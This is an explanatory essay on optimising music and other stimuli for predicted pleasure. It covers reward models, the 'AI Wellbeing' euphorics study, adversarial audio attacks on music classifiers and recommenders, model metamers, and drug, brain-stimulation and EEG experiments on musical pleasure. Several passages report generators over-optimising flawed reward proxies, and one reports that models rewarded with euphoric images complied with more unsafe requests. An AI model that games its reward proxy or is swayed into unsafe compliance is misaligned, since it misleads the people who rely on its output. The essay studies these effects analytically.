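A reward model that predicted preferences perfectly could still fail to predict how music affects people. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2026), 152 people listened to four one-minute pieces in September 2024, two meant to be calming and two meant to be invigorating. In each pair, the commercial generator Suno made one piece and a producer at the wellness music company Myndstream made the other, both from the same written brief.

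Across both pairs, participants preferred the AI piece in 51.2 per cent of choices and the human piece in 43.1 per cent. But when asked which piece conveyed the intended emotion more effectively, they chose the human piece 58.9 per cent of the time and the AI piece 33.9 per cent. Preference and judged effectiveness differed most for the invigorating pair among people who didn't know who had made each piece. Of the 20 who preferred Suno's piece, 13 judged the human piece more effective.

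Preference also depended on who people thought had made the music. Among listeners who saw no labels, 34 preferred Suno's calming piece, and 32 of them believed a human had composed it. A reward model trained on choices like these would partly learn which music people believe humans made.

The "effective" ratings were listeners' opinions, not measurements of mood. Participants also rated their own feelings after each piece, and the difference in those ratings was smaller. The two calming pieces relaxed people about equally. The human invigorating piece made them feel more energetic than Suno's did, except in the group given the wrong labels. Four pieces are too few to show how AI and human music compare in general. One of the researchers worked for Myndstream, although the other did the analysis independently.

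The result still matters for choosing a reward, because the same person can prefer one piece and, moments later, say that the other suited its purpose better. A company selling music for relaxation or exercise could train on preferences, raise its preference score, and end up with music that works less well for that purpose.

### Why the failures are monotonous

The failed outputs we know about were mostly music with too little variety. The piano clips resembled one another, the accompanist alternated between two chords, and the folk tunes got stuck on one note. None of these systems produced a drone or a burst of static that people loved. That is only weak evidence that the most pleasurable sound would still be music, because the systems had very little chance to produce anything else.

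Their output formats explain much of this. The piano generator can only write notes for a sampled piano, so even its strangest output is piano music. The accompanist can only choose from 2,821 chords. The KL penalty matters less than one might expect, since the piano generator still produced recognisable patterns of notes without it.

The result also depends on what the system learned before this training. A generator that has learned from piano music will almost never write a random scatter of notes, so training has almost no opportunity to reinforce one, even if the reward model would score it highly.

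When the format allowed output other than music, training sometimes produced it. In one variant, Wu and colleagues removed the hand-written rules from the accompanist's reward and kept the discriminator. The system began to produce sequences that weren't valid chords, because they ignored the convention that every chord has a beginning followed by a hold. Branwen's generator wrote free text, so it could write tunes that nobody could play. These outputs aren't rival pleasures to music, and some make no sound, but they show that the systems stayed musical partly because someone had written rules to keep them that way.

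The music prior is a better explanation for why the failures are still music than for why they are monotonous. Scoring clips one at a time is enough to make them resemble one another, but a single tune will repeat the same note throughout only if the reward model also doesn't penalise repetition or can't detect it. Short excerpts make this more likely. Meta's predictor takes ten seconds of audio, and Branwen judged most tunes on about the same amount.

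The monotony may sometimes come from the original model. Branwen notes that language models of GPT-2's generation often fell into endless repetition before any reward training. In the folk tune experiment, the generator was already prone to repetition, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. A penalty for moving away from the original model was unlikely to fix the problem, because the original model had it too.

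We can learn little from these outputs about what the most pleasurable sound would be like. Nobody has shown that listeners enjoyed them more than ordinary music, and the one musician whose complaint we have was bored. They are better evidence of which musical patterns a flawed score overrates when the search starts from existing music.

Branwen's suggested improvement to the method would test this more directly. It would drop the generator and adjust the notes themselves, step by step, to raise the reward model's score. The search would then no longer depend on what a trained generator was likely to write, and little besides the notation would keep it close to music.

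## What a search for pleasing stimuli finds when nothing keeps it close to music

Other researchers have already run searches that adjust a stimulus directly, as Branwen suggested, though rarely to find pleasing sound. When a neural network scores the stimuli and the search starts from noise, the winning stimulus often still looks or sounds like noise to people. Searches scored by people usually end with something those people recognise, but these searches also had much more music built into them, so the scoring may not be the only reason the results differ.

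### Turning choices into a score

The most direct search for a maximally preferred stimulus used AI models as the audience. In April 2026, Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities published *AI Wellbeing*. They measured what language models appear to like and dislike, then built inputs, which they call euphorics, that the models would like as much as possible.

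The researchers began the measurement by putting two conversations into a model's context, formatted as though the model had taken part in both. They then asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad", and the model had to answer A or B. Williams (2026) reports in *Do bots feel bad?* that the researchers collected such choices from 56 models and also used images and audio clips.

A statistical model then turns the choices into scores. It gives each experience an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers, and sets the probability of choosing A over B at

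Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the published scale, writing good news scores +1.09, coding +0.70 and a user's attempt to jailbreak the model (to talk it out of its safety rules) −1.63. If every spread were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the model would prefer writing good news to coding 71 per cent of the time. It would prefer coding to the jailbreak in all but about one comparison in 2,000.

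The example also shows that the score is least precise at the top of the scale, the end an optimiser moves towards. A stimulus that loses one comparison in 2,000 has a different score from one that loses one in 10,000, but it takes thousands of choices to tell them apart.

### Sunlight, bread and static

The researchers used reinforcement learning to optimise text. One result, made for Qwen 2.5 72B, begins "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves, gentle breeze" and goes on to children's laughter, fresh bread, soft grass under bare feet and a loved one's hand. In contrived comparisons, models chose text like this over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that they also chose inputs about cosy afternoons over curing cancer.

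It is easy to see why the passage might please, partly because of how the researchers generated it. *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, a polemical commentary that argues for the moral status of AI, reports that they produced the idyllic scenes under a "feasibility constraint", which required the text to describe something that could plausibly happen. The commentary also reports that without the constraint, the highest-scoring text did not look human at all.

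Images gave the search more freedom, because the researchers could adjust all 196,608 numbers in a 256 by 256 pixel colour image at once. They used gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each number would affect the score, then moves every number in the direction that raises it. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, describes a run on the model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B. The search started from random noise with a score of about −2, passed the score of the best natural image at around step 75 of 500, and settled near +4.5.

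The finished images look like static to people, but the models described them as kittens and baby pandas, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, or a blue-skinned Buddha in a garden with deer and butterflies. When a model ranked 30 images together with 644 written descriptions, it placed the euphoric images above at least 97 per cent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

The descriptions are surprisingly conventional. The models' favourite ordinary pictures were of mountain lakes, rainforests, happy faces and sleeping cats, according to the blog post *Be Nice to Your AIs, Study Might Suggest* (2026). Judging by the models' own accounts, the search found patterns, unreadable to people, that signal these familiar attractions more strongly, rather than a new kind of attraction.

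An image optimised for one AI model had little or no effect on another, so the static exploits something particular to that one network. If a music system maximised one model's predicted enjoyment in the same way, a second, independently trained model might detect this.

### What the models preferred to hear

Previous work on musical expectation compared pieces of music only with one another. In *Be Nice to Your AIs*, Ren's team also included other sounds and reported that the music clips had a median score of about +0.8, while speech, vocal expression, animal noises, sound effects and environmental sounds all clustered below zero.

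This is weak evidence that the most pleasurable sound would be music. The judges were language models trained on human writing, in which people often say they love music. A model that recognised a clip as music could prefer it for that reason alone, whatever it sounded like.

The more serious problem is that ordinary clips don't show where an unrestricted search would end. Among images, pictures of cats and lakes beat other ordinary pictures, but optimised static beat them all. The Center for AI Safety lists euphorics as text, images and soft prompts (strings of numbers fed to a model in place of words), but none as audio. If sound behaved like images, a waveform optimised from noise would outrank every recording in the collection. It would sound like a hiss to people, though the model might describe it as a string quartet.

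### Preference, judgement and role-play

So far "like" has meant only that a model chooses one thing over another, but Ren's team calls the score a measure of "functional pleasure and pain", meaning states that play the same role as pleasure and pain whether or not anything feels them. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, argues that the evidence doesn't yet establish that models have even these functional states.

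Williams accepts that the score reflects something inside the models. In twelve of them, the researchers predicted choices from internal activity with 82.9 per cent accuracy, almost as well as the statistical model fitted to the choices themselves (84.6 per cent). The activity was there before anyone asked the models to compare anything, but it could encode several things other than pleasure.

A system can prefer some outcomes to others without finding any of them pleasant. A person can also judge that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000 without feeling ten times as bad. An actor playing a role keeps track of the character's pain without being hurt, and a language model may similarly keep track of what a helpful assistant would feel. Williams points out that asking a model which experience made it happier assumes that it can be happy, which might prompt it to play such a character. The ethicist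 Jeff Sebo raises the same possibility in Gioino's *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (2026).

The sunlight passage fits the role-play reading rather well. It describes the smell of bread and the feel of grass, which a language model can't sense. It reads like a person's idea of a happy afternoon, which a model playing a happy person would probably choose.

The best evidence on the other side is that several measures moved together. The researchers had optimised only the choices between A and B, yet the models' self-reported happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and their answers to open-ended questions became more cheerful. Their scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, so the images weren't simply confusing them. The measures agree less closely for ordinary experiences. Across 42 models, the average correlation between self-reports and choices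 was 0.47, so one accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in the other. Role-play could also produce this agreement, because a model playing the same character throughout would give consistent answers.

Models' behaviour might reveal more than their answers. The researchers gave models a tool for ending a conversation, and models tended to use it more in conversations with low scores. Williams replies that models may have learned which topics are inappropriate, and that this could lead them both to end the conversation and to report feeling sad. Williams also objects that there was no equivalent test for pleasure, in which a model could act to get more of something.

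In another of the team's experiments, a model chose repeatedly among four unlabelled options, each of which led to a different pool of images. Over 100 rounds, three models picked the option with the euphoric images 61, 82 and 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. This closely resembles Olds's rat returning to its corner, and it is ambiguous in the same way, because a system may keep choosing a stimulus that it wants but doesn't enjoy.

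The choices may not even measure wanting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work for outcomes they rank highly. Blind judges compared essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical incidents, and preferred the work linked to the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A person who badly wanted something would usually try harder for it, though the models may have been doing their best in both conditions.

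*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more optimistic about measurement and proposes tests for when talk of an AI's welfare is justified. One test is whether different measures agree, and for the euphoric images they agree fairly well. Another is whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and the evidence for this is weaker. Models offered euphoric images as a reward complied with more unsafe requests than models threatened with unpleasant ones, but the difference was usually under 10 percentage points and mostly under 5.

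Williams doesn't claim that language models lack pleasure. Nobody has tested whether a model would act to change its own state, as a person does by taking a painkiller, or whether a bad state would bias its memory and attention, as bad moods do in people and other animals. Until someone does, the static is best described as the stimulus that a model most reliably chooses, which makes it a better example of maximising a proxy than of maximising pleasure.

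### Recordings that fool a network

Researchers have used the same mathematics on music for years, with the opposite effect on what people hear. *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* (2020) started with real recordings and a network that identifies the instrument playing. "White box" means that the attacker can inspect the network and calculate how its output depends on each sample of the waveform. The attacks cut the network's accuracy drastically, while the changes to the sound were "almost imperceptible". The paper supports the claim of imperceptibility with a comparison of signal and noise levels and with listening examples, which are weaker evidence than a blind listening test.

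Tiny changes to a recording can greatly alter its score because their effects add up across many numbers. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second contain 160,000 numbers. Suppose a score adds them up with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. If every number changes by the same tiny amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical effect on the score is proportional to the square root of 160,000, which is 400. If every number instead changes in the direction that raises the score, nothing cancels, and the effect is proportional to 160,000. The second change moves the score 400 times as far as the first, though it is no louder.

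Real networks are more complicated than simple sums, but for small changes to the input they often behave similarly enough for the trick to work. The trick requires control of individual audio samples, which the piano generator lacked because it could only choose notes. A system that produces audio directly and is trained hard on predicted enjoyment could in principle raise its score by adding faint noise, without otherwise changing the music.

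Recommenders can be attacked as well as classifiers. In *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval* (2021), Prinz, Flexer and Widmer attacked a working music recommender that suggested songs by comparing how they sound. Such systems treat a few songs, called "hubs", as similar to a great many others and therefore recommend them constantly. The researchers could turn a song into a hub by slightly altering its waveform. On a real service, this would raise the song's play count without making anyone enjoy it more.

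*Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) partly fixed this by changing how the recommender measures similarity, so that two songs count as close only if each is unusually close to the other. The share of successful attacks fell from about 44 per cent to less than 6 per cent, and those that still succeeded needed more audible noise.

These results date from 2020 to 2022 and come from networks much smaller than today's. The vulnerability still exists, since the euphoric images come from the same technique. Work on the musical version also continues. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) is about building a network to judge how alike two recordings sound. Such a network would help catch attacks, though it could have vulnerabilities of its own.

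### Noise that a network hears as speech

The attacked recordings remained music because they started as music and the attackers kept the changes small. Jenelle Feather and colleagues have shown what happens without those restrictions. Their best-known paper is *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023).

The word "metamer" comes from research on colour, where it refers to lights that are physically different but look the same. A model metamer is a stimulus that is physically different from a natural one but produces the same response inside a network. To make one from a recording, the researchers chose a stage of the network and noted its activity in response to the recording. They then started from noise and adjusted the waveform until it produced nearly the same activity, minimising

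‖activity(new sound) − activity(recording)‖²

The network then classified the new sound as it had the original. For the later stages of many networks, people couldn't recognise the new sound. The audio experiments mostly used speech, and listeners often couldn't identify the intended word.

If a network computes predicted enjoyment from its activity at some stage, two sounds that produce the same activity at that stage must get the same score. A waltz that scores 7.6 would therefore share that score with its metamers, many of which would sound like noise if the network resembles those that Feather's team studied. In a search from a random starting point, the score would not favour the waltz over these metamers.

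The static that scored highly on one vision model didn't do so on others, and metamers made for one network also tend to be unrecognisable to other networks. People were better at recognising the metamers that other networks recognised well. This suggests that much of the problem comes from quirks of individual networks, and that noise would be less likely to score highly with a panel of different networks. Changes to the networks' design and training also helped, but didn't close the gap with people. Resistance to adversarial attacks didn't guarantee recognisable metamers, so an enjoyment predictor that withstands small changes to a song might still give a hiss a high score.

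### Loops bred by listeners

People have blind spots too, but nobody can calculate how a listener's enjoyment depends on each of 160,000 samples, so a search with human judges has to play them whole sounds and see which they like. DarwinTunes, an Imperial College London experiment described in *Evolution of music by public choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012), did this by imitating natural selection.

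Each sound was a loop of about eight seconds, produced by a small computer program. The researchers began with 100 loops from randomly generated programs, which sounded like a jumble. Visitors to a website rated them on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". Whenever visitors had rated 20 loops, the software took the best ten, paired them up, and mixed the code of each pair, with a few random changes, to make new loops. Nearly 7,000 people took part, over about 2,500 generations.

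To check for progress, the researchers played people loops from different points in this history without saying how old each one was. Ratings rose quickly for the first 500 or 600 generations and then levelled off. By then the loops had clearer chords and more complex rhythms. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a discussion of whether culture evolves, notes that the loops' harmony and rhythm had moved towards what people commonly find pleasing in Western pop.

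The programs placed notes from the ordinary twelve-note Western scale at a fixed tempo, and every loop repeated by design, so the starting point was noisy only by musical standards. The programs couldn't have produced a cat's purr or a gust of wind. The listeners had also heard pop music all their lives, which biased their judgements towards music. The result therefore doesn't show that listeners with no composer to guide them will breed music out of noise because music pleases them most.

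Nor does the levelling-off mean that the loops had become as pleasing as possible. The researchers separated the change in each generation into two parts:

change in average appeal = gain from choosing the best loops − loss when their code is mixed

The gain was larger early on. As the loops became more intricate, mixing two good ones was more likely to spoil both, until the losses cancelled the gains. The plateau is therefore better evidence about this way of breeding loops than about the limits of musical pleasure. A human composer who combines two ideas can hear that the result is a mess and repair it. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* cites a commentary on the experiment that makes much the same point about guided changes in real music.

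Some musical structure can also emerge when nobody is choosing what they like. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* describes experiments in which people copied drum patterns, and the patterns soon acquired rhythmic features found in music across the world. Copying favours patterns that are easy to remember. Memory did not limit the DarwinTunes programs, but the listeners may have preferred patterns they could grasp quickly. If so, ease of learning and pleasure would be hard to separate.

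### Chords set by hand

Gibbs sampling with people gives listeners more direct control. Harrison, Marjieh and colleagues introduced it in *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), using the pleasantness of three-note chords as one example. Apart from its overall pitch, such a chord is defined by two distances, one from the bottom note to the middle note and one from the middle note to the top. A participant hears a chord and moves a slider that changes one distance until the chord sounds as pleasant as possible. The next participant starts from that chord and adjusts the other distance, and so on down a chain of people.

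If people are more likely to stop the slider at more pleasant positions in a particular way, a long chain visits each chord x with a probability proportional to

exp(pleasantness of x)

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, except that every chord starts out equally likely, whereas a trained generator multiplies the exponential by the original model's probability of producing x. Within the range of the sliders, the method therefore does not favour existing music. Averaging several people's settings at each step shifts the search from surveying towards optimising, because individual slips and oddities cancel out.

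The sliders moved continuously, so people could have settled on notes that no piano has, but the chains gathered around familiar Western chords such as the major triad. Familiarity may be part of the reason, but it isn't the whole explanation. In *Timbral effects on consonance disentangle psychoacoustic mechanisms and suggest perceptual origins for musical scales* (2024), Marjieh, Harrison and colleagues used this method and ordinary ratings with more than 4,000 people in the United States and South Korea. When they played artificial tones whose overtones were slightly further apart than those of a string or a voice, the intervals that people found most pleasant were also wider, and out of tune by Western standards. The choices therefore depended partly on the sound itself, and a search that was free to change the tone ended up away from the familiar scale.

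A chord is far from a piece of music because it has no rhythm and creates hardly any expectations. The experiments therefore show which combinations of tones people like, not what they would most like to hear for three minutes. The search could only find chords, because every position of the sliders produces one.

### What decides whether people recognise the result

| Search | What it adjusts | Starting point | Judge | What people perceive |
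|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euphoric images | Pixels | Random noise | One AI model | Static |
| Euphoric text | Words, limited to plausible events | A language model's own writing | One AI model | A pleasant scene |
| Attack on the instrument classifier | Waveform samples | A recording | One network | Almost the same recording |
| Model metamers | Waveform samples | Random noise | One stage of a network | Often nothing recognisable |
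| DarwinTunes | Programs that place notes | Random programs | Thousands of people | Loops close to Western pop |
| Gibbs sampling with people | Two distances between notes | A random chord | Chains of people | A consonant chord |

The clearest comparison is between the attacked recordings and the metamers. Both searches adjusted a waveform to get a particular response from a network, but the attack started from music and stayed close to it, while the metamer search started from noise. A network can be equally mistaken in both cases, so whether the result still sounds like music depends largely on where the search starts and how far it can move.

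With the euphorics, the kind of judge stayed the same and the researchers varied what the search could adjust. A search limited to plausible English sentences produced a scene people could picture, while a search free to change pixels produced what looked to people like static. A system that writes notes is more like the sentence search, and one that writes waveforms is more like the pixel search.

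The choice of judge also matters, but the evidence for this is the least clean. No experiment in the table let people steer a waveform from random noise towards whatever pleased them most, and it is hard to see how one could. A single pass through ten seconds of audio would take 160,000 slider settings, one per sample, and changing one sample makes no audible difference, so participants would have nothing to judge.

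One way around this is to give people a few sliders that control a generator trained on real sounds. Harrison and colleagues did the equivalent with faces, using a network trained to produce realistic ones. The result would then depend on the generator's training, and if that was mostly on music, the search would find music. The other way is to train a model of the listener and use it to score millions of waveforms. That search would not be limited by a generator's training, but the model would again be a network, prone to scoring static highly.

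## Whether a listener's pleasure can be raised without better music

The searches described so far changed the music but not whatever judged it. Neuroscientists have instead played people the same songs after changing their brains with drugs, magnetic pulses or electrodes. If listeners then enjoy a recording more, the extra pleasure didn't come from better music. Other researchers use brain readings to choose or alter the music as it plays, which is closer to what a commercial system could do.

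### Dopamine drugs

In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues had 27 healthy people listen to music in three sessions. In one session they took levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine; in another, risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors; and in a third, a placebo. Neither the listeners nor the experimenters knew which was which. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased enjoyment and motivation, and risperidone reduced both.

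Antoni Rodríguez Fornells, one of the researchers, told the University of Barcelona that enjoying a piece, wanting to hear it again and being willing to pay for it all depend on dopamine. Ferreri was more careful and told PsyPost that the team "cannot conclude that taking dopamine will increase your musical pleasure".

The result is hard to reconcile with the distinction between wanting and liking. In Berridge's account, dopamine drives wanting rather than liking, and rats with almost no dopamine still enjoyed sugar. Ferreri and colleagues suggest that dopamine may play a different or additional role in abstract pleasures. Alternatively, people who badly want to hear the next bar may report that wanting as enjoyment. Risperidone is also a sedating antipsychotic, so some of the drop in enjoyment may be due to drowsiness.

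A follow-up, *Dopaminergic signalling modulates reward-driven music memory consolidation*, tested the same kinds of drug on 29 people listening to music they didn't know. The drugs again changed how pleasant the music seemed, so the effect doesn't depend on memories attached to familiar music.

### Magnetic pulses

The reward system lies too deep in the brain for a magnetic coil to stimulate it directly from outside the skull. Mas-Herrero, Dagher and Zatorre (2017), in *Modulating musical reward sensitivity up and down with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, therefore aimed the coil at the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the upper forehead. An earlier study had found that exciting this region releases dopamine in the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens.

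Each volunteer attended three sessions. One used a pattern of pulses that excites the region, another used a pattern that inhibits it, and the third was a sham, with the coil turned so that the pulses missed their target. In every session, they heard the same five 45-second excerpts of their own favourite music, along with ten songs from the Canadian charts. They held down one of four buttons to show how much pleasure they felt, from neutral to chills. They could also bid up to two dollars for a copy of each chart song, from a budget they would otherwise keep. Mas-Herrero and colleagues treat the button presses as a measure of liking and the bids as a measure of wanting.

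According to McGill's summary in Hayward's *Brain stimulation can change how much we enjoy and value music*, the excitatory pulses raised enjoyment, physical signs of emotion and the bids compared with sham stimulation, and the inhibitory pulses lowered all three.

The favourite excerpts provide the clearest evidence, because the recordings were identical in every session. The chart songs differed between sessions, although the researchers matched the three lists for qualities such as tempo, energy and popularity. Volunteers might notice that the sham feels different, but expectation is less of a concern than in most such experiments, because both real patterns deliver 600 pulses to the same spot and volunteers have no obvious way of knowing which one is supposed to improve the music.

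The group later combined the method with brain scans of 17 people, in *Unraveling the Temporal Dynamics of Reward Signals in Music-Induced Pleasure with TMS* (Mas-Herrero, Dagher and colleagues, 2021). According to Medical Xpress (2021), exciting the circuit beforehand again increased pleasure, and the researchers attribute musical reward to communication between the brain's auditory and reward circuits. If so, the effect of the pulses still depends on the listener hearing something.

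Stimulating this region doesn't always produce the effect. *Exploring the Effects of Brain Stimulation on Musical Taste* reports a null result with a weak direct current instead of magnetic pulses. This counts against the idea that stimulating the region reliably changes musical enjoyment, though it isn't a failed replication, because the two techniques act on the brain differently.

### Opioids

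The evidence that opioids increase people's pleasure in music is weaker than the evidence for dopamine. Opioids ought to be the better candidate, because they increased rats' liking for sugar when they acted in the hedonic hotspots.

In *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids*, Mallik, Chanda and Levitin (2017) gave people 50 milligrams of naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and a placebo, a week apart. Four of the 21 participants withdrew after bad reactions to the drug and equipment failed for two more, which left 15. Each participant brought two recordings that reliably gave them intense pleasure, and moved a slider to rate their pleasure as they listened. Average pleasure was 6.33 out of 10 on the placebo and 5.78 on naltrexone, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.50). The published t-test (t = 1.72) would not be significant if it were two-sided, although a second test that reshuffled the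 data gave a much stronger result. Naltrexone also reduced activity in the muscles used for smiling and for frowning during the favourite music, so it may flatten emotion in general, not just pleasure.

According to *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (Putkinen, Seppälä and colleagues, 2025), two later drug studies failed to reproduce the effect on reported pleasure but did find that opioid drugs changed bodily signs of arousal. Opioids would then be a poor way to raise enjoyment, though they would readily cause false readings in a system that measures enjoyment through the skin.

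Putkinen and colleagues looked for signs that the brain releases its own opioids during music. They injected 15 women with a radioactive tracer that attaches to opioid receptors, then scanned them for 51 minutes while their favourite music played and, on another day, without music. Opioids released by the brain compete with the tracer, so less tracer should bind. But more bound during music in several brain regions. The researchers say they can't determine from their design whether this means more opioid activity or less.

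The researchers put more weight on the chills. Women who had more of them during the music scan had less tracer bound in the right nucleus accumbens (r = −0.52), as expected if opioids were being released. That correlation accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation among 15 people, and it could arise if women with fewer free receptors were simply more prone to chills. The experiment didn't change opioid levels, so it can't show that raising them would make a song more enjoyable.

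A brain reading doesn't necessarily measure enjoyment, even if it comes from the reward system. In *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans*, Fritz, Girbardt and colleagues (2026) scanned 15 people in silence, during pleasant instrumental music, and during a version of the same music made harsh by playing it in three clashing keys at once. Listeners rated the pleasant version 83.5 out of 100 and the harsh one 30.5. Binding at one type of dopamine receptor in the striatum differed slightly between music and silence, but averaged 1.22 for both versions of the music. Rewarding a generator for this reading would not favour the pleasant version. However, the scan averages over a long period, so it could miss brief responses that do follow pleasure.

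### One patient and Johnny Cash

The closest real case to a headset that stimulates the brain during a song is a single patient, a man with severe obsessive–compulsive disorder whom Mantione, Figee and Denys described in 2014. His doctors had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. He had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs, but was not especially devoted to music. Some months after the stimulation began, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought Cash's recordings and listened to almost nothing else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he lost interest in Cash and went back to his old favourites.

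The on-and-off pattern suggests that the current affected his taste in music. But this is one man, the observation wasn't a planned experiment, and he knew he had electrodes in his brain. The current may also have affected his taste indirectly, by changing his psychiatric symptoms.

He came to love one singer, which is odd if the current added pleasure directly, because he should then have enjoyed any music more, and silence too. Perhaps the current made him respond more strongly to music in general, and Cash happened to suit him best. Or it may have strengthened wanting, which would fit his attachment to one singer and would also fit the fact that other patients with electrodes in this area mostly couldn't tell whether the current was on.

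A drug treatment can also change a listener in ways that last after the drug has left the body. *Changes in music-evoked emotion and ventral striatal functional connectivity after psilocybin therapy* reports that, after psilocybin treatment for depression, music made patients feel less sad and more peaceful. They also became more able to feel pleasure in general, and those who had improved most a week later tended to enjoy the music more. This is closer to Pearce's proposal to raise a person's hedonic set-point than to the headset, because music would be only one of the things the person enjoyed more.

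### A playlist chosen by brain activity

Unlike these interventions, a closed loop adapts to the listener by measuring their response and using it to decide what to play next. Kondoh, Etani and colleagues (2025), in *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists*, built one using earphones that record EEG through an electrode in each ear. It is the closest system to Samim's proposed feedback loop that anyone has tested in this way, though it selects existing songs rather than generating new ones.

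The researchers first played each of 24 participants three songs that had given them chills before and three that another participant had chosen. They built two models for each person from these six songs. One predicted the person's pleasure from the sound of a song. The other used their EEG to tell whether they were listening to their own songs or someone else's, and the system treated that model's output as a reading of pleasure.

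The first model then ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts. Each person heard four playlists of seven songs, and each song played for 90 seconds. The researchers drew two playlists from the top of the ranking, to raise pleasure, and two from the bottom, to reduce it. In one playlist of each pair, the first model was retrained on the EEG reading after every song, which changed the ranking.

| Playlist | Average chills | Average pleasure rating (0–100) |
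|---|---|---|
| Raise pleasure, with EEG | 10.5 | 69.5 |
| Raise pleasure, without EEG | 9.5 | 60.1 |
| Reduce pleasure, without EEG | 6.3 | 51.1 |
| Reduce pleasure, with EEG | 4.9 | 49.2 |

The averages cover 20 people and, for chills, leave out the first song of each playlist. The playlist meant to raise pleasure with EEG produced about twice as many chills as its opposite, a statistically significant difference, so the whole system can distinguish songs a person will enjoy from songs they won't. It is unclear whether the EEG helped, because the same kind of playlist without EEG did nearly as well, and the differences between the two were not significant for either chills (p = 0.24) or pleasure (p = 0.44). With 20 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in pleasure runs from about 4 points in favour of the playlist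 without EEG to 22 points in favour of the one with it.

The EEG reading was clearly higher for the playlist that used it. Kondoh and colleagues take this as evidence that the loop works, but early over-optimisation would look the same, with the proxy rising more reliably than the pleasure. The reading also differed from listeners' ratings for the playlist meant to raise pleasure without EEG, which by the fitted estimates had the lowest reading of the four but the second-highest rating. That gap is within the margin of error.

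The model may have learned to detect recognition rather than pleasure, because each person's own songs were familiar as well as enjoyable. A system that maximised recognition would play people songs they already knew. The model's accuracy of 73.6 per cent is also probably inflated. The researchers cut the EEG into four-second windows that overlapped by half, then randomly assigned windows to training or testing. Many test windows therefore shared two seconds of recording with a training window, and almost all came from songs the model had trained on. Its accuracy on a new song could be much lower.

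Participants' own songs had produced 20.7 chills on average, about twice as many as the best playlist, in half the number of songs. This only suggests that listeners choose better than the system, because they had picked those songs for giving them chills, and the researchers chose the 90 seconds in which the chills usually came. The system had to choose from chart songs, which would have been little use for the participants who brought Brahms or Bruckner. People also heard their own songs first, before a long session that may have tired them. A fairer test would ask participants to choose from the same 7,225 songs as the system. The researchers disclose that they all work for the company that makes the earphones.

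This system's catalogue contains only chart songs. Even if the EEG reading were useless, the system would still play music, and at worst it would play the wrong songs.

### Learning to raise the signal

In neurofeedback, a machine shows people their own brain activity as it happens and they try to change it themselves, instead of the machine looking for music that raises the signal. Music is often the display or the reward. Sayal, Direito and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 such studies in *Music in the loop*. In one, white noise covered classical music and faded as a listener's alpha rhythm, which is linked to relaxed wakefulness, grew stronger. In another, gymnasts' favourite songs sounded thin and distant until their alpha rhythm rose. In a third, pianists adjusted their playing live according to activity in the listener's amygdala.

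In six of the studies, the researchers chose music because it evokes emotions and might help people regulate them. *Music-to My Brain*, a preprint of May 2026, targets reward instead. It uses an EEG marker of activity in the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. The researchers had checked this marker against brain scans. Participants listened to their favourite music, and as they raised the marker, the system altered the sound to make it more rewarding. Three double-blind studies, with 80 people in total, compared real feedback with a sham.

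People with real feedback learned to raise the marker. Some of the rise could have come from the feedback loop, since better sound should also raise activity in the reward system. Suppose a rise of one unit improves the sound enough to add another half unit, which then adds a quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the loop would double whatever the listener achieves alone. The stronger evidence of learning comes from the two studies with repeated training, where people could still raise the marker when the feedback was switched off.

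In one respect, this is closer to wireheading than anything else tested with music, because the listener gets better at directly raising a signal in their own reward system while the composition does not improve. Someone who could do this at will could stimulate their reward system somewhat as the rat does by pressing its lever, but without an electrode.

This training still differs from full wireheading in several ways. The main result concerns the marker, and activity in the ventral striatum can reflect wanting or anticipation as well as pleasure. People who regulated the marker better also described themselves as more capable of pleasure, but that correlation doesn't show that training made anyone enjoy things more. Listeners who raise the marker in silence may also be playing a favourite song in their heads. Sayal and colleagues describe an experiment in which patients with schizophrenia,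 left to find their own way of controlling another brain region, tended to imagine music. Finally, the training is intended to help people who have lost the capacity for pleasure, and for them raising the signal might restore the pleasure it normally indicates.

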